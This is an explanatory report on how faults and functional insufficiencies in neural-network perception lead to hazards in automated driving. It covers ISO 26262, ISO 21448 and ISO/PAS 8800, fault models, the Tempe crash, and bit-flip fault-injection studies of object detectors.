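# Linking fault models, fault injection and hazard analysis for learned perception in automated driving

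## How a fault in perception becomes a danger on the road

An automated vehicle drives itself for some or all of a journey, using software that works out what is on the road around it and decides how to respond. Engineers call the first task perception, and today it relies largely on machine learning. Developers train a neural network on many labelled road scenes until it can recognise cars, cyclists and pedestrians in scenes outside the training set. Nobody writes down the rule by which the network recognises a pedestrian, so carmakers cannot check that rule line by line as they do with ordinary software.

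Safety engineers analyse a learned perception component in two ways. Some insert faults on purpose and observe what the car does. Others start with the injuries they want to prevent and work back to the vehicle behaviour that could cause them. The two approaches start at opposite ends of a sequence of events that can begin with a flipped bit or glare on a lens and end in a collision.

### From sensors to steering

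The classical design is a series of modules. As *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it, a sensing layer collects raw data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and other instruments. Perception turns the data into a description of the scene. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds, planning generates a trajectory for the car, and control converts that trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

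Perception mainly gives planning a list of detected objects, with the type, position and size of each. The position and size are often given as a box drawn around the object. Planning also needs to know where the car can drive, and *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) counts drivable areas and lane markings among the things perception has to identify. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, modules process sensor data into a list of objects around the vehicle, detect traffic lights and crosswalks, and create an occupancy grid, which is a map of the surroundings in small cells, each marked free or occupied, according to *How to Drive* (2024).

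The later modules depend on this description. *MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing driving systems module by module, models prediction as a function that takes the set of objects detected at a given moment and returns one future trajectory for each. A pedestrian missing from the set therefore gets no trajectory. Unless another output, such as the occupancy grid, shows something where she is, the planner may route the car through that spot.

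The alternative is end-to-end driving, in which developers train the modules jointly or merge them into one network. The object list may then exist only as an internal signal, or not at all. The path from a fault to a dangerous manoeuvre is easier to follow in the modular design because engineers can inspect the object list between perception and planning.

### Broken parts and parts that were never good enough

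The rest of this report uses one running example. A car under automated control drives at 50 km/h along a city street. A pedestrian steps into its lane 40 metres ahead and stays there. The detector, a neural network that processes images from a front camera, misses her, and no other sensor detects her. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real vehicle.

The detector might miss the pedestrian because something went wrong in the equipment. For such cases, dependability research distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and his co-authors. A fault is the cause, such as electromagnetic interference that flips bits in the sensor data. An error is the wrong state that results, here a patch of corrupted pixels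 and then wrong values inside the network. A failure occurs when the service itself departs from what is correct, as when the system outputs an object list without the pedestrian. Many faults never cause a failure. If the flipped bits only darken a few pixels of sky, for example, the network still detects the pedestrian.

Whether something is called a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. The detector's failure is bad input to the planner, and for the vehicle as a whole it is an internal error that has not yet hurt anyone. "Perception error" is the usual name for the difference, at the boundary between perception and planning, between the scene that perception reports and the real one. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that these terms lack consistent meanings across standards and domains. It then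 adopts a software vocabulary in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, nearly the reverse of the order above. Readers therefore have to check which order each paper uses, and in this report the fault always comes first.

A hazard can also arise when every chip and every line of code works as built. Suppose low sun shines into the camera, the pedestrian's outline fades, and the network is poor at detecting people in glare. In its standard ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) calls this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency. It is either a gap in the specification or a limit in technical capability, and it contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. Here the insufficiency is the network's weakness in glare, and the triggering condition is the low sun. The two terms are easy to confuse, but the weakness is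 in the network, since a better detector would cope with the same glare. The standard illustrates the opposite error, a false detection, with an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes for it.

In both cases, the planner receives a list that is missing one pedestrian. Error-correcting memory can fix bit errors caused by interference, and more training images of people in low sun can reduce misses caused by glare, but neither remedy addresses the other cause.

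### What the engineers' tools take in and give out

A fault model lists the faults or errors under consideration and gives the location, form, duration and, if known, frequency of each. One entry could be "one bit in one network weight flips and stays flipped until restart". Another could be "the detector omits a pedestrian for up to three seconds", which describes the perception error without specifying its cause.

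Fault injection deliberately introduces faults from a fault model into a real or simulated system in a set of driving situations. It produces a record of what the system did and a verdict on whether each run was safe, according to a chosen rule. Nascimento and colleagues, for example, corrupted the information that perception delivers to control in simulated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and recorded collisions and the smallest distance to the nearest vehicle. They also repeat the field's long-standing caution that the results are meaningful only if the injected faults reflect realistic behaviour.

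Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) starts at the level of the whole vehicle, usually before anyone has decided how to build the function. The analysts work from a description of the function and the situations in which people will use it. They identify how the function could misbehave, combine each misbehaviour with a situation, and rate each combination by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. The output is a list of rated hazards, with safety goals for those that warrant them. In the running example, a safety goal might be "The car shall brake in time for a pedestrian in its lane."

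Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the parts. Analysts list the ways each component can fail and tabulate the effects, first on the neighbouring parts and then on the vehicle, often with a ranking of what to fix first. Fault tree analysis works downward from a single unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake for the pedestrian", to the combinations of causes that would produce it. If the car also had a radar that could detect the pedestrian, the tree would join "camera misses the pedestrian" and "radar misses the pedestrian" with an AND. If the two misses were independent, the probability of both would be the product of their probabilities. Independence is a strong assumption, since a fault in a shared power supply can disable both sensors at once.

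System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a control problem. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), STPA starts from a model of the controllers, actuators, sensors, human operators and surroundings. It identifies unsafe control actions, constraints that would prevent them, and scenarios that explain how they could occur. For example, "The planner does not command braking while a pedestrian is in the car's path" is an unsafe control action, and one scenario behind it is that perception missed the pedestrian. Such a scenario doesn't require any component to fail, so STPA works as well for insufficiencies as for faults.

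### Three standards and where they divide the work

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Part 3 describes how to carry out a HARA, and other parts describe how to avoid or control the random hardware failures and systematic failures that could violate the resulting safety goals. The series is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. The published edition dates from 2018. A successor to part 1, the vocabulary, is at the working draft stage, and ISO closed a comment period on the draft on 3 March 2026.

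ISO 21448 covers the cases in which that assumption does not hold. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. It applies to functions that depend on a correct picture of the surroundings, from simple driver assistance to full automation, and it explicitly mentions machine learning. It excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. The line between the two is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges in the introduction that a functional insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, but the countermeasures differ. The 2022 text is the first full edition. ISO is preparing a second edition to replace it and records that a working-draft study started on 3 July 2026.

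The same hazard can be judged differently under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road nearby, the system wrongly places it on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. In their HARA, they put this hazard in the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements under ISO 26262, because they considered the driver still responsible. Their ISO 21448 analysis called for an assessment of the remaining risk. A team that stopped after the HARA would have had no reason to look further at the perception software.

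ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) adapts both standards to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has less formal standing than an International Standard. It tailors ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems, extends ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies, and adds guidance on matters such as training data and safety requirements for the AI component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places the AI system and its models under ISO/PAS 8800, and keeps the complete vehicle function and the elements without AI under ISO 26262. On this division, the pedestrian detector's network falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while the braking function that depends on it falls under ISO 26262.

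ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes the vehicle's risk target has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component. It contends that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. Without that breakdown, a developer cannot say how often the detector can be allowed to miss the pedestrian.

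The specification is due for replacement, and ISO has listed it as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for part 1 (definitions and concepts) and part 2 (general requirements) of an International Standard numbered 8800. Both projects have only just started, so the 2024 text remains in use.

### From cause to harm

Six links lead from a cause to an injured person. The first ones resemble the chain in clause 6.7.1 of ISO/PAS 8800. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes that chain as running from a triggering condition through a fault or insufficiency to an AI error that can spread through the AI system. Another link, the unsafe control action, comes from STPA, and the last two come from the hazard model of ISO 21448.

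| Link | What it is | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A fault, or a functional insufficiency together with its triggering condition | Interference flips bits in the image data, or low sun meets a detector that is weak in glare |
| Error inside the component | A wrong state in the data or the network | The network's score for "pedestrian" drops below the threshold for reporting one |
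| Perception error | A difference between the reported scene and the real one | The object list lacks the pedestrian |
| Unsafe control action | A command, or the lack of one, that is dangerous in its context | The planner orders no braking |
| Hazard | A state or behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm | The car holds its speed towards a person in its lane |
| Harm | Injury to people | The car hits her |

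None of these links follows automatically from the one before. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second. Assume that braking starts 0.3 seconds after the first report of a pedestrian and that the car then decelerates at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v·t + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. This gives 4.2 metres plus 12.1 metres, or about 16 metres. That leaves nearly 24 of the original 40 metres, a distance the car covers in 1.7 seconds.

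If the detector loses the pedestrian for half a second, the only consequence is that the car brakes later. If it loses her for 1.5 seconds, the car stops about three metres short of her. If it loses her for 2 seconds, the car is still travelling at roughly 29 km/h when it reaches her. All three count as missed detections, and the number of missed pedestrians per thousand images would not distinguish between them.

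ISO 21448 treats the hazard as the source of harm, but harm occurs only if the hazard can do damage in that scenario and the people involved cannot control the situation in time. The pedestrian may prevent the harm by jumping back, or someone at the wheel may do so by braking.

Researchers who inject faults mostly work from the top of this chain, while hazard analysts mostly work from the bottom. The injected faults often don't correspond to any hazard the analysts have identified, and the results seldom change the hazard analysis.

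## What can go wrong in a learned perception component

Engineers traditionally describe how equipment fails by listing its parts, the ways each part can fail, and the rate of each kind of failure. A relay, for example, can stick open or stick closed, and engineers estimate how often each happens from handbooks and field returns, usually in failures per billion hours. If the failures are independent, they can then calculate the failure rate of a fifty-relay circuit with simple arithmetic.

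This doesn't carry over to a trained network. Its smallest parts are its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A detector typically has millions of them, and no single weight is responsible for recognising pedestrians. In the glare case, every weight holds the value that training gave it, but together the weights compute the wrong result and the network misses the pedestrian. Engineers therefore have no broken part or defective line of code to find.

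Failure rates are also a problem, because a network does not wear out as a relay does. Given the same image twice, the detector returns the same list of objects, apart from tiny rounding differences, so it will miss the same pedestrian again. Its miss rate therefore depends on the images it receives. A rate measured in Phoenix in summer reflects both the network and the conditions there, and the same network would have a different rate in Oslo in November.

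### Five classes of cause

An object list can be wrong in several ways. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, names three for a road sign detector: it can miss an object, add one that isn't there, or put a real one in the wrong position. A detector can also give an object the wrong type or report it late. The causes differ in which errors they produce and how long those errors last.

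Hardware faults occur in the chips, where a stray particle or a dip in voltage can flip a bit. How long the error lasts depends on where the bit is stored. A flip in the image buffer lasts until the next frame, a flip in a stored weight lasts until the computer reloads the weights, and a broken memory cell lasts until someone replaces the chip. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. For a weight of 0.5 in the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to 1.7 × 10³⁸. The list of detected objects may come out unchanged, full of phantom objects, or empty. The classical rate works best for this class of fault because chipmakers can measure how often bits flip. But engineers still need bit-flip experiments to work out how often those flips lead to missed pedestrians.

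Sensor faults occur before the image reaches the network. Mud on the lens hides whatever is behind it until rain or a washer removes it. A camera knocked out of alignment makes objects appear in the wrong place until someone recalibrates it. Suppose the camera in the running example sits 1.4 metres above a flat road and the software judges distance from the point where the pedestrian's feet touch the ground. At 40 metres, that point is 2 degrees below the horizon. If the camera tilts by half a degree, the software places her at 53 or 32 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. The error shrinks as the car approaches, to under two metres at a true distance of 16 metres.

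Hawkins describes a stage ahead of the detector that can reject images for low light, noise, visible camera damage or dead pixels, and so trigger a fallback to a safe state. This check will catch a dead camera much more easily than a tilted one, whose images look fine. For misalignment, Abbaspour and colleagues propose a self-check every ten minutes. The system would recalibrate or switch to another sensor if known points appear more than two pixels from where they should be in the image. They classify calibration drift as a functional insufficiency, though a loose bracket that causes drift would surely count as a fault. Suppliers can often give failure rates for a sensor's electronics, but nobody can estimate how often mud will cause a failure without knowing where the car will drive.

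Software and integration defects occur in the ordinary code around the network. The camera driver might deliver the colour channels in a different order from the training images, or attach the wrong time to a frame. Conventional software often crashes on malformed input, but a detector given swapped colours will usually keep producing plausible but worse boxes, so nobody notices. A frame that is 100 milliseconds older than its timestamp puts a stationary pedestrian 1.4 metres too far away at 50 km/h. One of the design-phase requirements that Hawkins takes from ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this class of defect. Developers have to identify the differences between the development environment and the computer in the car, and evaluate how those differences could affect the safety requirements. A failure rate means little for these defects, because every car with the defective version has the defect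 from the first day until the update, and how often it matters depends on how often the right conditions occur.

Faults in data, labels or training are introduced months before anyone drives the car. The training set may contain hardly any people in low sun, or annotators may have skipped pedestrians who were half hidden by parked vans. Every copy of the network then has the same weakness until the developer retrains it. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) lists data quality among the sources of faults in AI systems, alongside flawed algorithms and model design. It adds that such faults can stay hidden for some time because the surrounding system tolerates them. In a car that also had a radar, for example, the radar could compensate for the camera's misses for years. An audit can count wrong labels, but the count can't be converted into missed pedestrians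 per hour because nobody knows how much one wrong label changes what the network learns.

The remaining category is insufficiencies triggered by the scene, which are the hardest to count. They can produce any of the wrong outputs above, and they last as long as the triggering condition does. A detector that is weak in glare, for example, may stay weak for the whole length of a street that points at the sun. A developer can estimate part of their frequency by multiplying how often each listed condition, such as low sun, occurs by the share of pedestrians that the detector misses in that condition, then adding up the products. The sum omits conditions that nobody has thought of.

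The alternative is to estimate the error rate by driving and counting errors. Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a set of training slides for engineers, warn that the probability of an error may not be computable when the input space is this complex. Their example of a numerical target is a probability of less than one in a million per hour of driving that the system misses a nearby pedestrian twice in a row. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about three million hours without such an event (if the true rate were one in a million per hour, the chance of seeing none in three million hours would be e⁻³, or 5%). Strictly, the count starts again whenever the developer retrains the network. Mickle and Nelson would also require that the evidence cover sufficiently different types of pedestrians, which is a qualitative requirement.

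The last two classes overlap, because a gap in the training data does no harm until a scene exposes it. In the running example, both may well describe the same cause, and an engineer who enters them in a fault tree as independent events would then count it twice. The overlap is only partial, because a network can also have weaknesses that no one can trace to a particular flaw in its data.

### Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800

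The closest thing to an official scheme for describing these problems is clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). The clause covers error concepts, fault models and causal models in about four pages. It has three parts: a cause-and-effect chain (6.7.1), classes of root cause (6.7.2) and a classification of errors by their safety impact (6.7.3).

In the chain, a triggering condition can activate a fault as well as a functional insufficiency. This small change from ISO 21448 usefully covers mixed cases, such as a flipped weight that has no effect in daylight but ruins detection at dusk. Such a fault could stay in memory for hours, and a test that injected it on a sunny track would show no failure. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, clause 13 requires the safety analysis to identify the AI errors, faults and insufficiencies that the chain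 describes.

Mickle and Nelson group the causes of functional insufficiencies by the clause that deals with them. Data problems belong to clause 11, design problems such as the optimisation of the model's parameters to clause 10, and gaps in the requirements to clause 9. Their grouping leaves out hardware, although ISO includes random hardware errors in the scope of the document, along with systematic errors and output insufficiencies. Hawkins also covers only errors from functional insufficiencies and assumes that somebody else deals with the hardware and the computing platform. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if somebody then combines the two parts.

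Priyadershi and colleagues read 6.7.2 as a requirement to distinguish root causes from symptoms, and their experiment suggests that this is difficult. They applied seven kinds of disturbance, including fog, motion blur and excess brightness, at several strengths to 1,996 real driving clips and ran an end-to-end driving model on them. When they tried to identify the disturbance from the downstream signals, they were right about 30% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common one. In one case where brightness had caused the failure, a popular explanation method that ranks inputs by their influence ranked brightness eighth. The experiment covered only one model and one benchmark, but it gives reason to doubt that the cause of a failure can be inferred from the car's behaviour alone.

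Classifying errors by safety impact, the subject of 6.7.3, requires information from outside the detector, because missing a pedestrian can lead to a collision if the pedestrian is in the lane but not if they are behind a fence. The ISO document leaves much of the detail to developers because, according to its introduction, AI applications vary too widely and the state of the art moves too quickly for it to set detailed requirements on processes or products.

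### Turning faults into images

If every cause could be expressed as an altered image, a tester could feed the images to the network and see which ones it gets wrong, without touching the chips or the code. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) examine how far this idea goes in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Their application is a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, but the argument doesn't depend on aircraft. They start with three families of fault from dependability research, which are physical faults, development faults and interaction faults, the last of which come from the system's surroundings during use. They observe that, at the level of the network, a disturbance can enter only through the data. They therefore define a data threat as an input that could make the network fail, and treat it as the projection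 of a fault onto the space of possible inputs.

Some data threats violate the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which the maker designed the system. Any night-time image, for example, violates the ODD of a car that may only drive itself in daylight. Other threats fall inside the ODD but outside the distribution of the training data, such as a pedestrian in a carnival costume. Dario and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a network can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. They therefore treat inputs outside the "model scope" separately, meaning inputs that the network gets wrong however closely they resemble its training data.

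Glare and mud are easy to project onto the input space because a tester can paint both into an image. Training faults are harder to project. Some images would expose a lack of low-sun training examples, but someone has to find them, and Dario and colleagues judge this far harder for development and physical faults than for ODD violations. They also accept that some failures come from faults that no input can represent. A flipped weight is an obvious candidate, since the image is flawless and an otherwise identical car without the flipped weight would detect the pedestrian in it. A late frame is another, because the delay does not change the image. A test campaign that only alters images will therefore leave out most hardware faults and many integration defects, however many images it uses.

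### Errors that last

An altered image is also only one frame, and the running example showed that one frame seldom matters. The SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM), published in 2024, accounts for this in its definition of an error. It starts from the ISO 26262 definition, a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. STEAM adds that what counts as correct depends on the module. Perception has a ground truth, since the pedestrian is either in the lane or not, but prediction has none. A prediction error is more like leaving out a likely future, such as one in which the pedestrian keeps walking.

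STEAM then covers runs of errors over time. A hazardous error sequence is a particular run of errors that leads to hazardous vehicle behaviour, and a hazardous error pattern describes a class of such runs by their timing and size. One pattern might be that the detector misses the obstacle for more than a given total time during the approach, whether in one gap or several. Sequences also cause further sequences downstream, as when a run of perception errors produces prediction errors and then bad plans. A companion method, MoSAFE, works backwards from dangerous vehicle behaviour to these patterns.

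The model also groups scene conditions by what they affect. The colour of the pedestrian's coat affects only the camera image, road friction affects only whether unbraked motion will hurt her, and her presence in the lane affects both. Triggering conditions are always among those that affect the input, so a tester can vary these to look for misses and vary the conditions that affect harm to look for collisions.

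The chance that a detector misses a pedestrian for many frames in a row can't be calculated from its per-frame miss rate alone, because misses in consecutive frames can be correlated. Suppose a camera delivers 20 frames a second and the detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her for 1.7 seconds, or 34 frames in a row, would be about one in 10⁴⁴. In low sun the chance is much higher, because whatever hid her in one frame is still there in the next.

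Requirements that count frames have the same weakness. Hawkins requires the detector to find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. If that figure is an average over all signs, a detector could miss one sign in twenty in every frame and still pass. Hawkins does consider how many frames of detection the vehicle needs for each sign, but the final wording omits that number, which is what keeps the car from running the junction.

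Total missing time can also mislead, so a pattern of misses has to be defined to fit the way the planner uses its input. In the running example, the car has to start braking within 2.0 seconds of the pedestrian stepping out. Suppose the planner ignores any object until the detector has reported it in six consecutive frames, which takes 0.3 seconds. If the detector repeatedly reports her for four frames and then misses her for two, it misses her for less than 0.7 of the 2.0 seconds. The car could still brake in time after a single gap of 1.7 seconds at the start, but with this pattern the detector never reports her in six consecutive frames, so the car never brakes.

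### The Tempe crash

Something close to this happened on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's output in its 2019 report on the crash. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, lidar registered an unknown object. The classification then alternated between "vehicle" and "other" over the following seconds, and at 2.6 seconds it became "bicycle".

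Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the pedestrian's tracking history, the earlier positions it could have used to work out where she was heading. It then predicted that she would stay where she was. When one classification lasted long enough to build a new history, the system predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed hard braking for one second, as it was designed to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

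A count of missed detections would show almost nothing wrong, because the system detected an object there nearly all the time. It made errors in classifying the object and predicting its motion, and the rule about tracking history turned classification errors into prediction errors. All of this could happen without any component breaking. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, which ISO 21448 would call an insufficiency of specification. It also found that the probable cause of the crash was that the human operator, who was distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road. That finding concerns the last link of the chain, from hazard to harm.

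### Causes in the running example

The table applies the classes of cause to the pedestrian 40 metres ahead.

| Cause | Where it enters | How long it lasts | Can its frequency be known? | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip in the image buffer | Memory, during one frame | One frame | Yes for the flip; its effect needs experiments | Usually a correct list, at worst one bad frame |
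| Bit flip in a stored weight | Memory that holds the network | Until the weights are reloaded | As above | Anything from no change to no pedestrian at all |
| Mud on the lens | Camera | Until rain or a washer removes it | Only for known roads and weather | No pedestrian while she is behind the mud |
| Camera tilted by half a degree | Camera mounting | Until recalibration | Partly, from service records | A pedestrian at 53 or 32 metres |
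| Frame 100 ms older than its timestamp | Code between camera and network | Until a software update | No rate; every car with that version has the defect | A pedestrian 1.4 metres too far away |
| Too few low-sun images in training | Training set | Until retraining | An audit can count images, not misses | No pedestrian, but only in scenes that expose the gap |
| Low sun, with a detector weak in glare | Scene | As long as the car faces the sun | Partly: frequency of low sun times the miss rate in it | No pedestrian, possibly for seconds at a stretch |

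## Injecting faults into the processor and the neural network

Researchers measure how often a flipped bit makes a network miss a pedestrian by deliberately flipping bits and comparing the network's detections with those from an undisturbed run.

Researchers mostly inject faults in software, by changing one of the network's numbers to represent a physical fault. Simulating the chip itself would be more precise, but it takes far too long. *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 10,000 days for a small network on a graphics processor. Changing a number and running the network on a few images takes about a second. This method works well for faults in memory, but less well for faults in the circuits that multiply and add, because one such fault can corrupt many results at once.

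### One flipped bit

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and 23 mantissa bits that set its digits. If s is the sign bit, and E and M are the exponent and mantissa read as whole numbers, the value is (−1)^s × 2^(E−127) × (1 + M/2²³). For example, a weight of 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³, so its E is 124, or 01111100 in binary.

To inject a fault, a program loads the trained network, picks a weight, inverts one of its 32 bits, and writes the result back. The weight's new value depends on which bit the program inverts. The program then runs the network on an image, compares the detections with those of the intact network, and restores the weight.

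| Inverted bit | Value of the weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15625 |
| 0 (lowest mantissa bit) | 0.156250015 |
| 22 (highest mantissa bit) | 0.21875 |
| 23 (lowest exponent bit) | 0.3125 |
| 29 (second-highest exponent bit) | 8.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 30 (highest exponent bit) | 5.3 × 10³⁷ |
| 31 (sign bit) | −0.15625 |

Suppose the network multiplies this weight by an input of 2 and adds the product to other products that total 0.8. The correct sum is 1.1125. A flip in bit 0 changes it by 0.00000003, which is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size, so rounding usually removes the error. A flip in bit 29 removes the product from the sum, but it is only one of millions in the network. A flip in bit 30 raises the sum to about 10³⁸, which makes the other products negligible. The next layer uses this number in many sums, and it dominates those too. The largest number the format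 can hold is 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the result may soon overflow to infinity, or become "not a number" (NaN) when the computer subtracts infinity from infinity.

The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2. Trained weights cluster around zero, so flipping that bit nearly always makes the weight enormous. The exponent bits just below it are usually 1 already, so flipping one shrinks the weight towards zero. Consistent with this, *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022), an Intel Labs and Technical University of Munich study of object detectors, found that almost all the serious damage from weight faults came from the highest exponent bit.

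Intermediate values need a different method because the network computes them only when it processes an image. PyTorch, a common framework for building neural networks, lets a developer attach a function called a hook to any layer. The hook runs after the layer computes its output and can flip a bit in one value before the next layer reads it. The corrupted value lasts only for that image, whereas a corrupted weight affects every image until the program restores it.

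### PyTorchALFI and the bookkeeping of a campaign

A few lines of code can flip one bit, but flipping thousands and recording the effect of each requires a dedicated tool. PyTorchFI provided the basic injection routines for PyTorch. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) describes PyTorchALFI, an extension from Intel Labs that added the record-keeping.

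The tester set up a PyTorchALFI campaign in a configuration file, choosing whether to corrupt weights or intermediate values (one run could not mix them), which layers to include, and whether to flip bits or substitute random numbers. For flips, the tester also set the range of bits to draw from, and for weights, whether a fault lasted for one image, a batch of images or a whole pass through the data. The total number of faults was the number of images times the number of passes times the faults per image. The tester could also choose layers with probability proportional to their size, which is sensible because stray particles hit large areas of memory more often than small ones.

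The tool sampled all the faults before processing the first image and saved them as a matrix with one column per fault. For a fault in an intermediate value, the column gave the layer, the channel, the position within that channel and the bit to flip. A second file recorded each value before and after its flip, the direction of the flip, and any infinities or NaNs that followed. The tool also saved the settings and, for object detectors, the class, score and box of every detection.

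The saved matrix made campaigns repeatable. After adding protection to the network, a developer could reload the old faults and run the original, faulty and protected networks side by side on the same images. Because the faulty and protected networks received the same faults, any difference between their results came from the protection.

Fault-injection settings strongly affect the reported error rates. Gräfe and colleagues flipped one bit per image in the weights of VGG-16, an image classifier, and report a wrong output in 11.8% of cases. They flipped only exponent bits, which make up a quarter of each weight's bits. Flips elsewhere seldom matter, so the rate for a flip anywhere would be nearer 3%. A rate quoted without the bit range could therefore be off by a factor of four.

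Hegde and colleagues also built their injector on PyTorchFI, so this family of tools was still in use in 2026. The PyTorchALFI settings define a fault by layers, bits and images, and none of them specifies a driving situation or a hazard that the fault might cause.

### Why average precision misleads

Object detectors are usually scored by average precision. An evaluator sorts all detections of one class by the detector's confidence, goes down the list, and records at each step the precision (the share of detections so far that are real objects) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the score for that class, and the overall score is the average over classes.

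Qutub and colleagues argue that this score is a poor guide to the effects of hardware faults. It pools objects from all images, so a hundred phantom objects in one image count the same as one phantom in each of a hundred images. At 20 frames a second, a car would lose reliable perception for one frame in the first case and for five seconds in the second. Because the score ranks objects by confidence, a few high-confidence phantoms lower it sharply, while any number of low-confidence ones barely change it. Rare classes also count as much as common ones.

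In their experiments, average precision overstated the effect of some faults and understated that of others. With one weight fault per image, the average precision of the YOLOv3 detector on the KITTI driving images fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, but in an example with the same detector and data, the faults corrupted only 3.2% of 1,000 images. For Faster R-CNN, another detector, faults in intermediate values changed average precision on KITTI by less than 0.1%, but they corrupted 0.7% of the images, which lost about a third of their correct detections on average.

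Qutub and colleagues propose counting images instead, using a measure called IVMOD that has two versions. IVMOD-SDC (for silent data corruption) is the share of runs in which a fault changes the number of phantoms or missed objects in the image without producing an infinity or NaN. IVMOD-DUE (for detectable uncorrectable errors) is the share of runs with an infinity or NaN, which software can detect. Neither version measures how severe the damage is, so they add measures that do, including the number of phantoms, the share of correct detections lost, and the area of the image that phantoms cover or that missed objects leave falsely empty.

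Across the detectors and datasets, 0.4% to 1.8% of faults in intermediate values and 1.5% to 4.2% of faults in weights led to silent corruption. The rates for weights are roughly in line with the one in 32 (3.1%) chance of hitting the highest exponent bit at random. The corruption was often severe. In YOLOv3 on COCO, a large set of everyday images, a harmful flip in an intermediate value added 333 phantoms on average and removed 42% of the correct detections. Faster R-CNN produced almost no phantoms but lost between 10% and 33% of its correct detections. The two detectors would therefore contribute to different hazards, since phantoms can make a car brake unnecessarily and lost detections can make it hit someone.

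The study also covered permanent faults, in which a bit is stuck at 1. The team injected 1,000 of them while YOLOv3 processed a video of 126 frames, and counted a false object, or phantom, as persistent if it appeared in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames (about half a second). After correction for the bits the team had skipped, about 3% of weight faults produced a persistent phantom. For faults in the highest exponent bit of a weight, the rate was 96%, and the phantoms covered more than 81% of the image on average. Real objects went persistently missing much less often. A plausibility check should fairly easily catch a phantom that fills most of the image, but one video and one detector are weak evidence of how often cars would need such a check.

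### Faults that corrupt many weights at once

*Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, examines faults that spread over several weights. Its framework, FIERA, treats a layer's weights as a table with one row per filter, so a layer with 32 filters of 12 × 3 × 3 weights becomes 32 rows and 108 columns. FIERA can corrupt a single cell, part of a row (which damages one filter), part of a column (which damages the same position in several filters), a diagonal trail or a dense block.

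Munir applied FIERA to YOLOP, a network that detects objects, drivable road and lane lines in one pass. For each fault pattern he sampled 385 of 204,000 possible configurations, enough to estimate a failure rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. Damage along a row or in a block did much more harm than damage to a single weight. Lane line detection degraded most, while the confidence of object detections was comparatively robust. A campaign that corrupts only one weight at a time may therefore underestimate the harm a faulty chip can do.

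Munir also concludes that faults mainly distort the shape of the output and seldom make detections collapse. That partly reflects his main fault model, which adds random noise in proportion to the normal spread of the weights and so never produces a weight of 10³⁷. FIERA can flip bits, but the main campaign did not use bit flips, so the result doesn't contradict the sudden losses that Qutub and colleagues observed.

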